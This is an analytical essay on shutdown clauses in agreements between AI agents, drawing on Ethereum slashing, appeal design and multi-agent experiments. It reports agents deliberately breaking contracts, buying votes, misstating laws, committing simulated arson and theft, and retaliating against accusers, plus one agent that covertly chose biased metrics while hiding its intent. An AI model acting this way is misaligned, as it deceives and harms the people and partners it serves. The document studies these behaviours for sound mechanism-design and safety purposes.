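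One common cause is a rule that every copy of a model misreads. A's agents might all take a quota on total processor time to mean a quota per machine. Strictly, they would be breaking the agreement, so a conviction would be correct. But no penalty deters an agent that thinks it is complying, so for A these shutdowns have much the same effect as false triggers. All the clause can do is give A a reason to test, before signing, how its agents read the rule.

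Experiments by Anthropic suggest that copies make the same choices surprisingly often. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Agents in another group were told only to make something impressive. Although they could talk to one another, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar failures. Anthropic explains that only the model, the software around it and the context distinguish one agent from another, so if one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

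These experiments didn't involve contracts, and the agents shared a model and often a prompt, which agents from two different companies might not. Still, all agents bound by a clause read the same text, so they may be especially likely to interpret it the same way, whether or not that reading is correct.

Judges can share errors too. The calculation with two meters assumed that their errors were independent, but two copies of one model reading the same log would be closer to a single meter. Anthropic found that every model it tested in the software-rewriting experiment mistook its rivals' conflicting instructions for sabotage, and a second copy of the same model might well have reached the same verdict.

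Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only a few developers can afford to build the most advanced ones and their training data overlaps. They recommend using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. The host could also pause all shutdowns for review if the trigger fired for many agents within an hour. That would limit the damage from a bad update but also protect agents that broke their quotas together on purpose.

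### Validator slashing on Ethereum

The closest existing mechanism is slashing, a penalty that some blockchains impose on the computers that maintain them. On Ethereum, these computers are called validators, and they propose blocks of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. Operators deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, for each validator. Slashing destroys part of that deposit and forces the validator out of the network over about 36 days.

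*Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, from Ethereum's documentation, lists three offences: signing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one and would in effect change history. The proof is always a pair of contradictory messages signed with the validator's key. Anyone can check the signatures, so nobody has to judge motives, and a rival can't fabricate the evidence without stealing the key. Validators earn a reward for reporting an offence, but Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that the reward is kept small to avoid encouraging false reports.

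This makes q extremely low for a validator that never signs twice, but it doesn't prevent accidents. Rated's *Slashings*, a running count that includes cases from March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, with at most 77 in any one. Three operators ran 257 of these validators, and individuals running their own validators made up another 227.

Nearly all of these seem to have been mistakes. In *Slashing* (2026), a chapter of the online handbook eth2book.info, Benjamin Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to keep a validator online if one failed. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators.

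Such mistakes often affect many validators at once. In February 2021, 75 validators run by one firm, Staked, lost a total of about 18 ETH because of a technical fault, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021). On September 10, 2025, the network slashed 40 validators, most connected to the operator Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) attributes this to operator error and rules out a fault in the validators' software.

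The record fits Green and Porter's prediction that punishments continue even though hardly anyone cheats. It doesn't prove that slashing deters attacks, because most operators may never have wanted to attack.

Ethereum's developers have cut the penalty for an isolated offence. By Rated's figures, a validator with 32 ETH at first lost about 0.25 ETH, later 0.5 and then 1, but now loses about 0.0078. Edgington had called the initial penalty "unduly harsh" because its only effect was to punish small operators for setting up their machines badly. A slashed validator also loses income and pays small penalties for missed votes until it can withdraw.

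A second penalty, 18 days after the offence, depends on how many others the network slashed at about the same time. If B is the validator's balance, S the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T the total stake on the network, the penalty is

min(B, 3SB/T).

Active validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). With that total, the formula gives the following penalties for a validator with 32 ETH.

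| Stake slashed at about the same time | Second penalty (ETH) |
|---|---|
| This validator alone | 0.00007 |
| 40 validators of 32 ETH each | 0.003 |
| 1 percent of all stake | 0.96 |
| 10 percent of all stake | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 32 (the whole balance) |

An operator who causes an accident loses little, even if it affects dozens of validators, while offenders who make up a third of the network lose their entire stake. Polkadot, another blockchain, also varies its penalty by severity, from 0.01 to 100 percent of the stake, according to its *offenses and slashes*.

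Ethereum punishes failures more harshly when many happen at once, whereas a host that stopped shutdowns for review would treat mass failures more leniently. The harsher penalty makes sense on Ethereum because a mass offence could be an attack on the whole ledger. It also gives operators a reason to use different software from one another, which makes shared failures less likely.

The same rule would be unfair in the cluster if the host's meter had failed, because the penalty would be largest when the most agents were wrongly blamed. The host could reduce this risk by requiring each agent to sign its job requests and counting only signed requests as proof of a breach. A larger penalty for simultaneous breaches would then fall mainly on operators whose agents had sent the jobs, and who could have tested them or used more than one model.

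## Handling a disputed verdict

If the cluster's host finds that A's agent broke the quota, A may disagree, so the agreement has to give A somewhere to appeal. Anthropic notes that agents now enter markets with "no court to appeal to". An appeal also comes too late if the host has already deleted the agent.

### What a dispute can be about

A might dispute the facts. The meter may have counted a job twice, or another company may have run a job under A's account. Better records can often settle this. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a building whose verifier program refuses a cooling plan. An operator who thinks the refusal was wrong can appeal to an independent audit body, where people decide the case using the verifier's calibration record as evidence. Nobody can observe how a refused plan would have turned out, so the paper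 suggests replaying it on a more detailed model with the actual weather and occupancy. The host could likewise publish its meter's error record and run A's jobs through a second meter.

A might instead accept the log but dispute the meaning of the rule, for example by arguing that the quota applied to each machine and not to the total. More data won't settle this. The judge could rule on the meaning, leave the agent running this time and apply the ruling from then on. That is fair to an honest agent, but it lets every agent break the rule once without being shut down for each ambiguity it can find.

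A may instead admit the breach but offer the excuse that it was an accident or that someone ordered it. If A gave the order, this may excuse the agent but not A, which should still bear the loss. If B asked for the extra jobs and A can produce the signed request, B has no complaint, so the judge must be allowed to look at such a request. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another, and a separate model judges whether an agent broke the norms. That model is instructed to consider only the norms and the agent's recent actions, without assumptions about the wider context. A judge with those instructions would see the overrun but not B's request.

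Accidents are the hardest excuse to handle, because an agent that plans a breach can also plan to make it look accidental. If every guilty agent claimed an accident and the judge believed half of them, p would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the smallest V that deters would rise from 1.33 to 2.86. Ethereum avoids the problem by accepting no excuses, although nearly all its slashings seem to have been accidents. A milder rule would reduce the penalty for a proven accident from a shutdown to a short pause.

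Finally, A might say that the host lied or favoured B. The host can't settle that complaint itself, so someone else has to hear it, using evidence that the host doesn't control.

### From notice to shutdown

A procedure for the cluster could have five steps. The times are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Time | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The host tells A which rule its agent broke and which log entries show it | Minutes | Warns a guilty agent, which may hide evidence or move its work |
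| Pause | The host suspends the agent's access and keeps its memory | Until the review ends | Penalises guilty and innocent agents alike |
| Evidence | A, B and the host submit logs and signed requests | One day | Gives a guilty agent time to construct a defence |
| Review | Someone other than the host decides | Two days | Frees some guilty agents |
| Shutdown | The host revokes the credentials and deletes any memory the clause covers | Final | Imposes the loss V |

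The host should pause the agent and save a copy of its memory as it sends the notice. The memory may show why the agent acted as it did, so deleting it early could destroy A's defence or the proof of A's guilt. It may also contain A's business secrets, so the reviewer should read it and B should not.

Several proposals for agent systems include parts of this sequence. *Law at the Speed of AI* requires someone to verify a breach before other agents restrict their dealings with the offender. The restrictions must be proportionate to the breach and end once it is remedied. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) holds a disputed release of a new agent skill until a named authority confirms it, and requires more than one type of evidence. For high-value commitments, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators,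 standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, but warns that this works "only at human speed". *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an example of review at that speed. An agent has blocked a €340,000 payment based on a news record that is allegedly outdated, and a panel of three people has 72 hours to decide. The panel can see exactly which database the agent consulted and when.

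If A's agent earns 2 a day, a three-day pause costs A 6. If the host wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest agents in a round, the pause costs each honest company an average of 0.3 a round, even if the review clears every accused agent. Breaking the quota raises the chance of a pause by 0.75, which makes the expected loss 4.5, against a gain of 1. The pause is therefore enough to deter a small breach without the final shutdown.

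If the agent could work normally during the three-day review, one that expected to lose could break the quota every day and gain another 3. The shutdown would also come later, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss delayed by three days counts for only 0.73 of its full value. For a quota, it is better for the host to enforce the limit itself until the review ends. This lets the agent continue its permitted work while preventing further breaches. An agent accused of leaking data would still need a full pause, because the host may have no similar way to limit the harm.

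The agreement should also fix what happens if the review misses its deadline. A gains by stalling if the agent is then released, and B gains by stalling if the host then shuts it down. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts faulty agents in a quarantine that doesn't count towards heavier sanctions. If nobody repairs an agent in time, it faces the ordinary scale of penalties, which ends in a ban. *A Contract-Centered Architecture* reduces what the system can do when nobody can reach the responsible authority. For the cluster, an enforced quota is the safer default, because it protects B without destroying anything of A's.

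### How an appeal changes the calculation

The accurate host in the earlier example had a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-trigger rate of 0.05, so the clause worked if V was between 1.33 and 20. Now add a review that frees 80 percent of the innocent agents and 10 percent of the guilty ones. If every convicted agent appeals, the rates after review are

p = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

q = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

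The lower limit on V becomes 1/(0.72 − 0.01) = 1.41, and the upper limit becomes 1/0.01 = 100. The review weakens deterrence slightly but makes the clause acceptable to companies with far more to lose. An operator that would lose 20 previously gained nothing by signing, but now expects 1.8 instead of 1. A three-day pause for every accused agent would reduce this advantage and lower the upper limit to 70.

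A review can strengthen deterrence if it rarely frees the guilty. In this example, the smallest V that deters would fall below 1.33 if the review freed fewer than 5 percent of guilty agents while still freeing 80 percent of innocent ones. A review could also make a clause workable for the inaccurate host, with rates of 0.3 and 0.2, for which no clause worked before. If it freed 10 percent of the guilty and 80 percent of the innocent, those rates would fall to 0.27 and 0.04, and any V from 4.35 to 25 would work.

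All of this depends on the reviewer knowing something the first judge didn't. If the reviewer freed half of each group, p and q would both halve, just as they would if the reviewer drew lots. A reviewer who only rereads the same log may do little better.

### Why the guilty appeal too

A guilty agent has a 10 percent chance of winning its appeal. If appealing carries no fee or penalty, the agent gains 0.1V on average by trying, so every guilty agent appeals and the reviewer has to handle every case. If agents can keep working normally during the review, even an agent with no chance of winning will appeal for the extra days.

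The host could ask for a deposit D and return it only if the appeal succeeds. An innocent agent wins back V with probability 0.8 and loses the deposit with probability 0.2, while a guilty one wins with probability 0.1 and loses the deposit with probability 0.9. Each appeals if it expects to gain:

Innocent: 0.8V > 0.2D, which means D < 4V

Guilty: 0.1V > 0.9D, which means D < V/9.

Any deposit between V/9 and 4V therefore deters the guilty from appealing but not the innocent. That range is 0.28 to 10 for an operator with a V of 2.5, and 2.2 to 80 for one with a V of 20. A deposit of 3 works for both, so the host doesn't need to know V precisely. The next table uses a deposit of V/5 and leaves out the cost of the pause.

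| | No appeal | Free appeal | Appeal with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty agents the host shuts down | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Innocent agents the host shuts down | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Lowest V that deters | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Highest V worth signing for | 20 | 100 | 83 |

A deposit lowers the upper limit because an innocent agent that loses its appeal also loses the deposit. A small operator may be unable to pay the deposit. The calculation also assumes that agents know whether they are guilty. An operator whose agent misread the rule may appeal in good faith and lose, which is a reason to charge no deposit when the dispute is about the rule's meaning.

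If the deposit works, only innocent agents appeal. The reviewer still can't be lenient, as in Green and Porter's cartel, because guilty agents would start appealing again if it freed everyone who appealed.

### A panel of agents as judge

A panel of AI agents could review a case in minutes, which would remove most of the harm caused by the pause, but Anthropic's experiments raise doubts about how accurate such a panel would be. In what psychologists call a hidden-profile test, groups of four agents discussed cases such as hiring or buying property, then voted between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85 percent of the time in groups running Mythos 5, the best model tested, and 17 to 36 percent of the time in groups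 running the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give it a majority 31 percent of the time, because a majority takes at least three votes.

A quota dispute could easily have this structure. All four members of a panel might have seen the log that shows A's agent over its limit, but only one the maintenance report on the meter. The test was designed to mislead, so it doesn't show how often a panel would err in ordinary cases. But a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, which suggests that every panel member should get the whole file. A single well-informed reviewer may also be better than four who each know only part of it.

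Witnesses may also lie. Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped enough for the agent to detect this, though it wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. A panel should therefore know which witnesses would gain from a conviction.

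### The vote to remove Mira

The members of a group can also judge one another by a general vote. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each run for 15 days with ten agents that could make laws but also steal and burn down buildings. One town mixed models from four developers. If a proposal to remove an agent passed, an AI agent acting as administrator carried it out.

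In one town the agents removed a member called Mira. ThePrint, quoting The Guardian, reports that agents drafted an "agent removal act" because they were so concerned about others' behaviour. Emergence AI's own article, *Emergence World*, reports that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that the vote took place in the mixed town, after Mira and its ally Flora had burned public buildings and then fallen out. The two agents had committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded acts of violence, theft and arson.

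It is harder to say whether the removal was valid, because Akkil and colleagues give two versions of the voting rule. In their description of the town, a vote needs 70 percent of the eligible agents present, but under the first article of the town's constitution it needs 70 percent of all agents. If five out of ten agents attend, four votes are enough under the first version and seven are needed under the second. The original constitution also had no article on when the town could remove a member. The paper doesn't recount the vote on Mira, so it is unclear which count made Mira's vote decisive and what offence, if any, the vote was about.

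The agents sometimes misstated their own laws. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" when the town had rejected it, and another agent in the mixed town claimed, 37 hours after a proposal failed, that it had passed. Agents also tried to buy votes. In the town that ran only on Grok, a model from xAI, they made about 25 explicit offers, though Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. A group that judges by vote needs an official text of its rules and a fixed list of voters.

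The accused probably shouldn't be on that list. In a group of three, 70 percent means all three, so no agent could be removed without its own consent. Mira's vote shows another difficulty, which is that an agent may agree to a loss that falls on someone else. If A's agent accepted a guilty verdict, A would lose its service and data, so a confession should count only if A confirms it. Emergence AI describes the case as voluntary self-termination, but the agents had also drafted the removal act out of concern about behaviour. A single event in one simulation is weak evidence of how often agents would accept such a verdict.

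### When the host cheats

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of this town in *Guardrails Between Agents*. The last of their four studies tested a dishonest judge. Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, belonged to three companies. One company hosted the town, blocked forbidden acts such as theft, kept the only log and ruled on every report. In some runs, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed a false report against another company's agent every four simulated hours.

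The alternative was a record shared by all three companies. Agents signed every action, and an action took effect only if both other companies accepted it. A report succeeded only if both companies other than the accused agent's found the signed entry for the crime. Each arrangement ran five times with an honest host company and five times with a cheating one.

| | Host as sole judge, cheating | Shared record, same cheating |
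|---|---|---|
| Crimes by the host company's agents | 71 | 0 |
| False reports upheld | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Genuine complaints upheld | 0 of 42 | No crimes to report |

When the host company was honest, neither arrangement let any crime through. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the results don't measure how often a host would cheat, and the researchers say that the outcomes in the table followed from the design. They also have an interest in the result, because two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

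The researchers expected the agents of the two honest companies to stop complaining once their complaints failed, but they filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. None of them proposed removing an agent of the cheating company, although they could have. A and B shouldn't rely on their agents to notice that a judge is corrupt.

The shared record would need a change before two companies, A and B, could use it alone. If the accused agent's company has no say in the verdict, B alone decides whether A's agent is guilty. A third party would have to check the signatures, or the agreement would have to accept only proof that anyone can verify. In larger groups, requiring every other company to agree would let a company friendly to A block a correct verdict by denying that it found the entry. A signed record can prove that an agent sent a job, but not what an ambiguous rule meant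 or whether the agent sent it by accident.

### False accusation and extortion

A rival may gain from a shutdown even if nobody broke the rules. Suppose B takes over A's machine time after a shutdown and earns 1 more a day for 20 days. If the host upholds 5 percent of false reports, each one is worth 1 to B on average. B would file them constantly if reports were free, but a deposit of just over 1.05, lost when a report fails, would stop this. With the review described above, the host upholds only 1 percent of false reports, so a deposit of about 0.2 is enough.

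Those percentages describe honest mistakes, but B may also be able to fake evidence. If B could forge log entries well enough for half of its false reports to succeed, each report would bring in 10 on average, and the deposit would have to be at least 20. Few honest victims would risk that much to report a real breach. Accepting only signed job requests as proof, as suggested earlier, would work better. B could still set a trap by asking A's agent to run a joint task that exceeds the quota and then reporting it, so A's agent should get such requests signed too.

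B could also demand money for not filing a report. How much A would pay depends mainly on when the pause begins. Suppose A is innocent, its V is 20, and a pause would cost it 6. If any accusation starts the pause, A should be willing to pay up to 6.2 to avoid one, even though the final verdict is 99 percent likely to clear it. If the pause starts only after the host has checked the log and found a breach, the expected cost of an accusation falls to 0.5. The host should therefore never pause an agent on a rival's word alone. A deposit also helps, because B would lose money by carrying out its threat, so A could ignore it.

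If A's agent did break the quota, B can sell its silence for much more. The payment may still deter A, as it did when B could sell forgiveness, but it doesn't help other customers harmed by the breach. Any customer should be able to file a report, so that B can't sell the others' silence without their agreement. There is little evidence on how often agents would attempt such extortion. Akkil and colleagues defined a category for blackmail and coercion over votes but did not measure it systematically.

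Penalties for false reports can also fall on honest accusers. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for lies in the agents' logs, and it marked some true reports of theft and arson as fabrications. Of its 28 accusations of deception in the mixed town, they confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not check the other 9. The host should therefore keep an accuser's deposit only when the evidence contradicts the report, and return it when the evidence is inconclusive. Accusers also face retaliation. In the earlier studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, offenders committed dozens of crimes against agents that had reported them. The host could keep the accuser's name secret in a large cluster, but if only two companies share the machines, A will know who reported it.

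## Testing whether agents keep the agreement

There seems to be no published case of AI agents writing a shutdown clause into an agreement with one another, or of researchers testing agents under one. The nearest event is the vote to remove Mira, which OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) lists as "self-deletion" alongside arson, theft and violence. Akkil and colleagues gave all five of their towns the same power to delete a member by vote, so they had no town without it for comparison. The power didn't guarantee peace, since the Grok and Gemini towns were extremely violent, although agents in the Claude town committed no crimes. Any fall in crime in Mira's town after the vote may only mean that one of its two main offenders had gone.

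Agents don't seem inclined to write self-termination clauses themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, pairs of models agreed on 159 contracts for regular deliveries. They could have included a term that ended all dealings after a breach, a milder penalty than shutdown, but they did so only when the researchers prompted them. Evidence on whether agents would keep an agreement under threat of shutdown therefore has to come from tests with smaller penalties or none.

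### Fines in a simulated town

Before their test of a cheating host, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran three studies, two of them on sanctions, in a similar town of ten Grok agents. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and could commit four offences: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

| Study | What it compared | Runs | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No enforcement, and software that blocks some or all offences | 21 | 3 days |
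| 2 | No enforcement, sanctions after an offence, and blocking | 26 | 3 days |
| 3 | Two kinds of sanction, with reports accepted from anywhere | 10 completed | 2 days |

In Studies 2 and 3, agents usually benefited from offending. Punching or intimidating another agent raised the offender's Influence, a score that determined its pay for a work shift. A victim or witness could report an offence. If the report was proven, the offender lost more Influence than it had gained from the offence, but it stayed in town.

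The researchers compared two kinds of proof. With witness evidence, the simulation decided each report at random, using the rates at which police in New South Wales clear up similar crimes, such as 49 percent for intimidation and 7 percent for arson. With a signed record, every action carried its agent's signature, so a report of a real offence always succeeded. The totals below cover five runs of each kind.

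| | Offences | Offences by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no sanctions | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, witness evidence | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 3, witness evidence | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2, agents committed more offences with sanctions than without. But they could report an offence only at the police station, and few walked there, so most offences had no consequences. Study 3 let them report from anywhere, and the share of offences they reported rose to about a third. Agents proved 92 percent of the reports they supported with the signed record, compared with 42 percent of those they supported with witnesses. The three reports that failed despite the signed record did not match any offence.

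Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In Study 3, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next offence was one simulated hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. The sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

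### Why offending still paid

The result is less surprising once the size of the fine is taken into account. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common offence. It gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a proven report cost 210. With a third of offences reported, the expected loss was

0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69 with the signed record

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 with witness evidence.

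Both figures are below the gain of 80, so agents could expect to gain from intimidation in either case. Under the rule pV ≥ gain, with V at 210, deterrence required a detection rate of at least 80/210, or 38 percent. With the signed record, which made proof certain, agents would have had to report 38 percent of offences, but they reported 33 percent. With witness evidence, they would have had to report 78 percent. Under the same rule, raising the fine to about 240 points with the signed record, or 500 with witnesses, would also have been enough.

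An agent that wanted Influence and knew the odds would therefore have kept offending, and the studies don't show that it would ignore a larger penalty. But it is doubtful that the agents were weighing the reward against the risk at all. In part of Study 2, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, which removed much of the reward for offending, but offences fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

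Anchor had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than something to avoid. In the terms used here, the fine's V may have been zero or even negative for Anchor. Anchor committed 86 percent of the offences in Study 3, so the study mostly tested one agent whose instructions encouraged the behaviour the fine was meant to deter.

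The profile alone doesn't explain the behaviour. In Akkil and colleagues' mixed town, an agent with the same name and profile ran on a Gemini model and committed only 3 of the 237 recorded acts of violence, theft and arson. The two towns differed in other ways, including the reward for offending, but the comparison is a reason to test a clause on the models and instructions it will apply to.

The results for the other nine agents were more encouraging. In Study 3 they committed 11 offences with the signed record and 28 with witness evidence, and in Study 2 they also committed fewer with the signed record. Deterrence may explain this, but the prompts also differed. Agents with the signed record read that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others read only that it might be. The researchers can't tell whether the proof itself or the wording of the prompt made the difference. The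 numbers are also small, and runs with the same rules varied widely, from 2 to 123 offences per run in the five Study 2 runs with the signed record.

Unlike a fine, shutting Anchor down after the first proven report would have prevented it from committing any further offences in that run, whether or not it cared about the penalty. This benefit is separate from deterrence. It comes only after the first breach, and only if the operator can't start a replacement with the same instructions.

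### Blocking offences and reporting them

Studies 1 and 2 also tested software that checked each action before it took effect and blocked all four types of offence. Agents committed no offences in the eight runs with this software, though they made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor.

The zero follows from the design, since agents cannot carry out an action that the software refuses. Their reactions are more informative. Anchor kept trying, so the refusals prevented harm without changing what it attempted. In one of the Study 1 runs that allowed a limited number of each offence, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Similarly, if a host blocks overuse of processors, agents could start overusing the disk. Study 1 also included runs in which every action was signed but none was blocked or punished. These runs averaged 8.7 offences, against 12.3 without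 signatures, but the researchers found no meaningful difference.

Offenders sometimes attacked agents that had reported them. In Study 2, they committed 28 such offences in the runs with witness evidence and 33 in the runs with the signed record, 25 of them in a single run. In Study 3, the figures were 15 and 17. Some of these attacks may have been coincidence, because an agent that offends almost every hour will often hit someone who has reported it. Still, if agents learn that reporting makes them targets, they may report less, and the detection rate would fall for everyone.

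### Breaking contracts on purpose

The agents in the town never signed its rules. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests whether models carry out a contract between a customer and a supplier, which is closer to an agreement. In the main setting, a caterer delivers dishes over eleven weeks in which payment and production alternate. Prices change, ingredients spoil and some deliveries go missing. Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, played both roles with instructions to maximise their own profit.

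To test whether the models kept contracts, apart from how well they negotiated them, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts. The partner was a program. One version kept the contract until it saw the model break it, then stopped dealing with the model. Against this version, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and the role. A program built to comply, playing the supplier, broke it first in 2.8 percent.

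GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as the customer. It usually withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond by stopping deliveries. This is an example of the last-round problem. A poorly chosen measure, such as the share of compliant turns, can hide this kind of breach, because the same model complied on 83 percent of the turns it took before any breach by its partner.

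Breaches stayed frequent even as the researchers made the contracts easier to fulfil, raising the chance of success from 55 percent to 95 percent, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, made with the help of a language model, classed 93.6 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 percent of suppliers'. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped because it judged that continuing would cost more than losing the payments.

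That supplier compared the gain from a breach with the loss, and a self-termination clause depends on agents making this comparison. The gains were often modest. GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of 366 as a customer, compared with 344 for the compliant program, so it gained about 22 per game by breaking contracts. A loss of 25 or 30 with reliable detection might have removed the advantage in a typical game, though not in games where the gain was much larger than average. The researchers didn't test such a penalty.

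When the researchers used the prompt to tell the models not to break a contract first, or to tell them that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. Profits fell as well. With both additions to the prompt, the models earned substantially less as suppliers than the compliant program did.

This is only partly reassuring for B. A sentence in the prompt is easy to add and can do much of what a penalty is supposed to do, but A writes its own agent's prompt, B can't see it, and A profits if the sentence is missing. The result also suggests that when a clause is tested, agents may break fewer promises simply because they have read a text about keeping them. Breach rates also varied widely between models in the CT-Bench games, so a clause could look effective only because the tester chose a reliable model.

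### When the power to punish does not help

People often keep cooperating in a group when they can punish free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment of this kind with language models. The game was much like the one with the fined students, but it had groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. In one version, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player after seeing what everyone had put into the pot.

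In the human experiments, this option raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In Teo's simulations, it lowered them slightly at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, players that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted players that contributed less.

The models were small members of Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 family, and they hardly adjusted their play from round to round, even when the prompt announced the last round. A player that doesn't look ahead can't respond to a threat. When the software couldn't read an answer, Teo counted it as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher. More capable models could well behave differently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe,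 and a repeated donation game in which costly punishment helped a population of agents running one model keep cooperating.

The result only partly applies to self-termination clauses, because Teo's players chose whom to punish. A clause specifies the breach in advance and leaves the penalty to an executor, which should prevent agents from punishing cooperators. But it will not help if agents fail to connect a breach with a shutdown that comes later.

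Teo tested the same sanction under four names: punishment, deduction, fee and points. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points". The 7-billion-parameter model's averaged 16.0 under "fee", 12.6 under "punishment" and 15.6 when it couldn't punish at all. No name worked best throughout, but changing the name sometimes had a larger effect than adding the sanction.

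### Agents with incompatible orders

Agents may also break an agreement, or never reach one, because their operators want incompatible things. In Anthropic's software-rewriting experiment, researchers assigned three copies of the same model each a different programming language to use. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Agents running on every model mistook the conflict for sabotage and retaliated, but the outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes, though they often locked one another out first. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or without a settlement. In many successful episodes, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised in notes to one another, undid what they had done and asked for a human to step in.

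Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the software performed in each language and let the winner take over the project. In Anthropic's example, the agent working in Rust won, and the two losers stood down and gave up their users' instructions. Anthropic calls this a "self-negotiated commitment device".

This is the best evidence so far that agents can design an agreement with a bad outcome for some of them and then keep it. The losers faced no penalty for breaking it. However, the agents were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to trust one another.

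The tournament also had two weaknesses that a self-termination clause could share. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that purpose. A company's agent could similarly propose a trigger that favours the company, such as a quota on a resource that its own jobs rarely use. The losing agents bargained away orders that belonged to their users, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the users had agreed. Agents that can do this might also stake their own shutdown, so A should set limits before its agent negotiates.

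### A test plan for a clause

A and B could first test their clause on a simulated cluster. The simulator records every job, so the testers know which agents broke the quota regardless of the host's verdict. They can set p and q exactly by having the host convict at random, with probability p for a guilty agent and q for an honest one. They can set V by changing how a shutdown affects the operator's score, for example by deciding how much unfinished work a replacement can recover.

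An agent that calculates will keep the quota if (p − q)V is at least 1. The plan below starts from a clause that should work and changes one thing at a time.

| Condition | p | q | V | (p − q)V | What a calculating agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clause | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.88 | Keeps the quota |
| Poor detection | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.63 | Breaks it |
| Many false triggers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | Breaks it |
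| Small loss | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.38 | Breaks it |
| Same clause, different words | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.88 | Keeps it |
| No clause | – | – | – | 0 | Breaks it |

If agents keep the quota in every condition, they don't need the clause. If they break it in every condition, they resemble Anchor, and a larger V will probably not help. If breaches change with the wording while p, q and V stay the same, the deterrent may disappear when somebody rewrites the contract.

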